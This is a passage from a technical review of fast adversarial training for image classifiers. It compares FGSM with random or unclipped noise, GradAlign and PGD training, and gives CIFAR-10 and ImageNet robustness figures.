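At larger perturbation limits, the random start stops working. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it left the network with 0% accuracy at $\epsilon = 10/255$. They proposed GradAlign, a penalty that directly raises the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point chosen by adding random noise. GradAlign prevents the collapse but makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training because, like Bishop's explicit slope penalty, it needs second derivatives.

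### Stronger noise without clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got a similar effect more cheaply by changing the noise itself. They treat the noisy image as a new training image and attack that. Each coordinate of the noise is uniform between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, the FGSM step has size $\epsilon$, and nothing clips the result.

Clipping removes much of the attack's effect when the noise is strong. Suppose each pixel may change by at most 8 brightness levels, and the noise has raised one pixel by 14. An attack of 8 levels brings the total change to 22 or 6, depending on the sign of the gradient. Clipping reduces the 22 to 8 and leaves the 6 alone, so the difference between the two shrinks from 16 levels to 2, and the network trains mostly on noise.

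One comparison tested the effect of clipping alone, using noise of up to 8/255 and a step of 10/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 was 46.08% with clipping and 49.68% without. At $\epsilon = 10/255$, where the original random start had failed completely, the method with its usual stronger noise reached 41.56%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise helps only by shortening the change. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the new changes are about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM changes, yet training does not collapse. Lengthening the step without noise doesn't help, and lengthening it with too little noise makes training collapse again. At 8/255, with noise of up to $\epsilon$, raising the step from $1.25\epsilon$ to $1.5\epsilon$ cut the accuracy from 49.68% to zero.

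Both explanations can be right, for different amounts of noise. A short step stays where the loss is already nearly linear, and strong noise seems to make the loss closer to linear over a wider area. de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images after training and found no sharp peak with their method. They connect this to Bishop's penalty on steep slopes but leave a full theory to later work.

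The advantage on ImageNet is much smaller. Their accuracies under PGD were:

| L-infinity limit | Plain FGSM | Random start, clipped | Strong noise, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.21% | 36.86% | 38.07% |
| 4/255 | 25.86% | 25.12% | 26.28% |
| 6/255 | 0.08% | 16.49% | 17.12% |

Plain FGSM does not collapse at the two smaller limits, so there is little for added noise to prevent. The random-start results are also several points below those Wong and colleagues published, so the training recipe matters more here than the kind of noise.

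*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that starting from earlier attacks on the same image gives better robustness than starting from random noise, but requires storing a change for every training image. The paper's own method uses random starts because, with a suitable step size, they give nearly as much robustness while using fewer resources.

### Noise alone, attack alone, and both

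In 2017 researchers could still argue that noise should replace adversarial training. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) pointed out in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training strengthens a network in only one direction per image, which leaves it open to randomised and transferred attacks. Gaussian noise covers many directions and teaches the network to lose confidence gradually as inputs move away from an image. They combined the noise with hidden units with capped outputs, and reported better results than the best defences of the time.

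Their criticism was fair for one-step training, as the discovery of catastrophic overfitting later confirmed. But it doesn't follow that noise can replace adversarial training, and Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 control experiment had already provided evidence against this.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The last five rows use the same 18-layer design and PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, while the first two come from a separate set of experiments.

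| Training | Right under PGD | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 1.1% | Robey and colleagues |
| PGD examples | 47.1% | Robey and colleagues |
| FGSM examples, no noise | 0.0% | Wong and colleagues |
| FGSM examples, random start | 46.1% | Wong and colleagues |
| FGSM examples, unclipped noise | 49.7% | de Jorge and colleagues |
| PGD examples, seven steps | 50.7% | Wong and colleagues |
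| PGD examples, ten steps | 50.5% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |

Noise and a full FGSM step together nearly match PGD training at this limit, though neither protects the network by itself. The short step of 7/255 shows that noise isn't strictly necessary here. At larger limits, PGD training is clearly better. With early stopping at $\epsilon = 16/255$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 30.65% for ten-step PGD training and 22.24% for the random start. De Jorge and colleagues found that their method also falls further behind PGD training as the limit grows.

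The table does not show whether extra noise improves PGD training, which often already starts from a random point. Dang and colleagues reported such a gain, but their attacks did not account for the noise that the defence added at test time. The combination is better supported for smoothed classifiers, where adversarial training against the vote increased the certified radius.

These figures compare ways of training small networks between 2020 and 2022, and don't show the best accuracy that larger networks can reach in 2026. Even in 2020, some methods did better than standard PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite Croce and Hein's re-examination of published defences, in which only methods that used additional training images brought real improvements.
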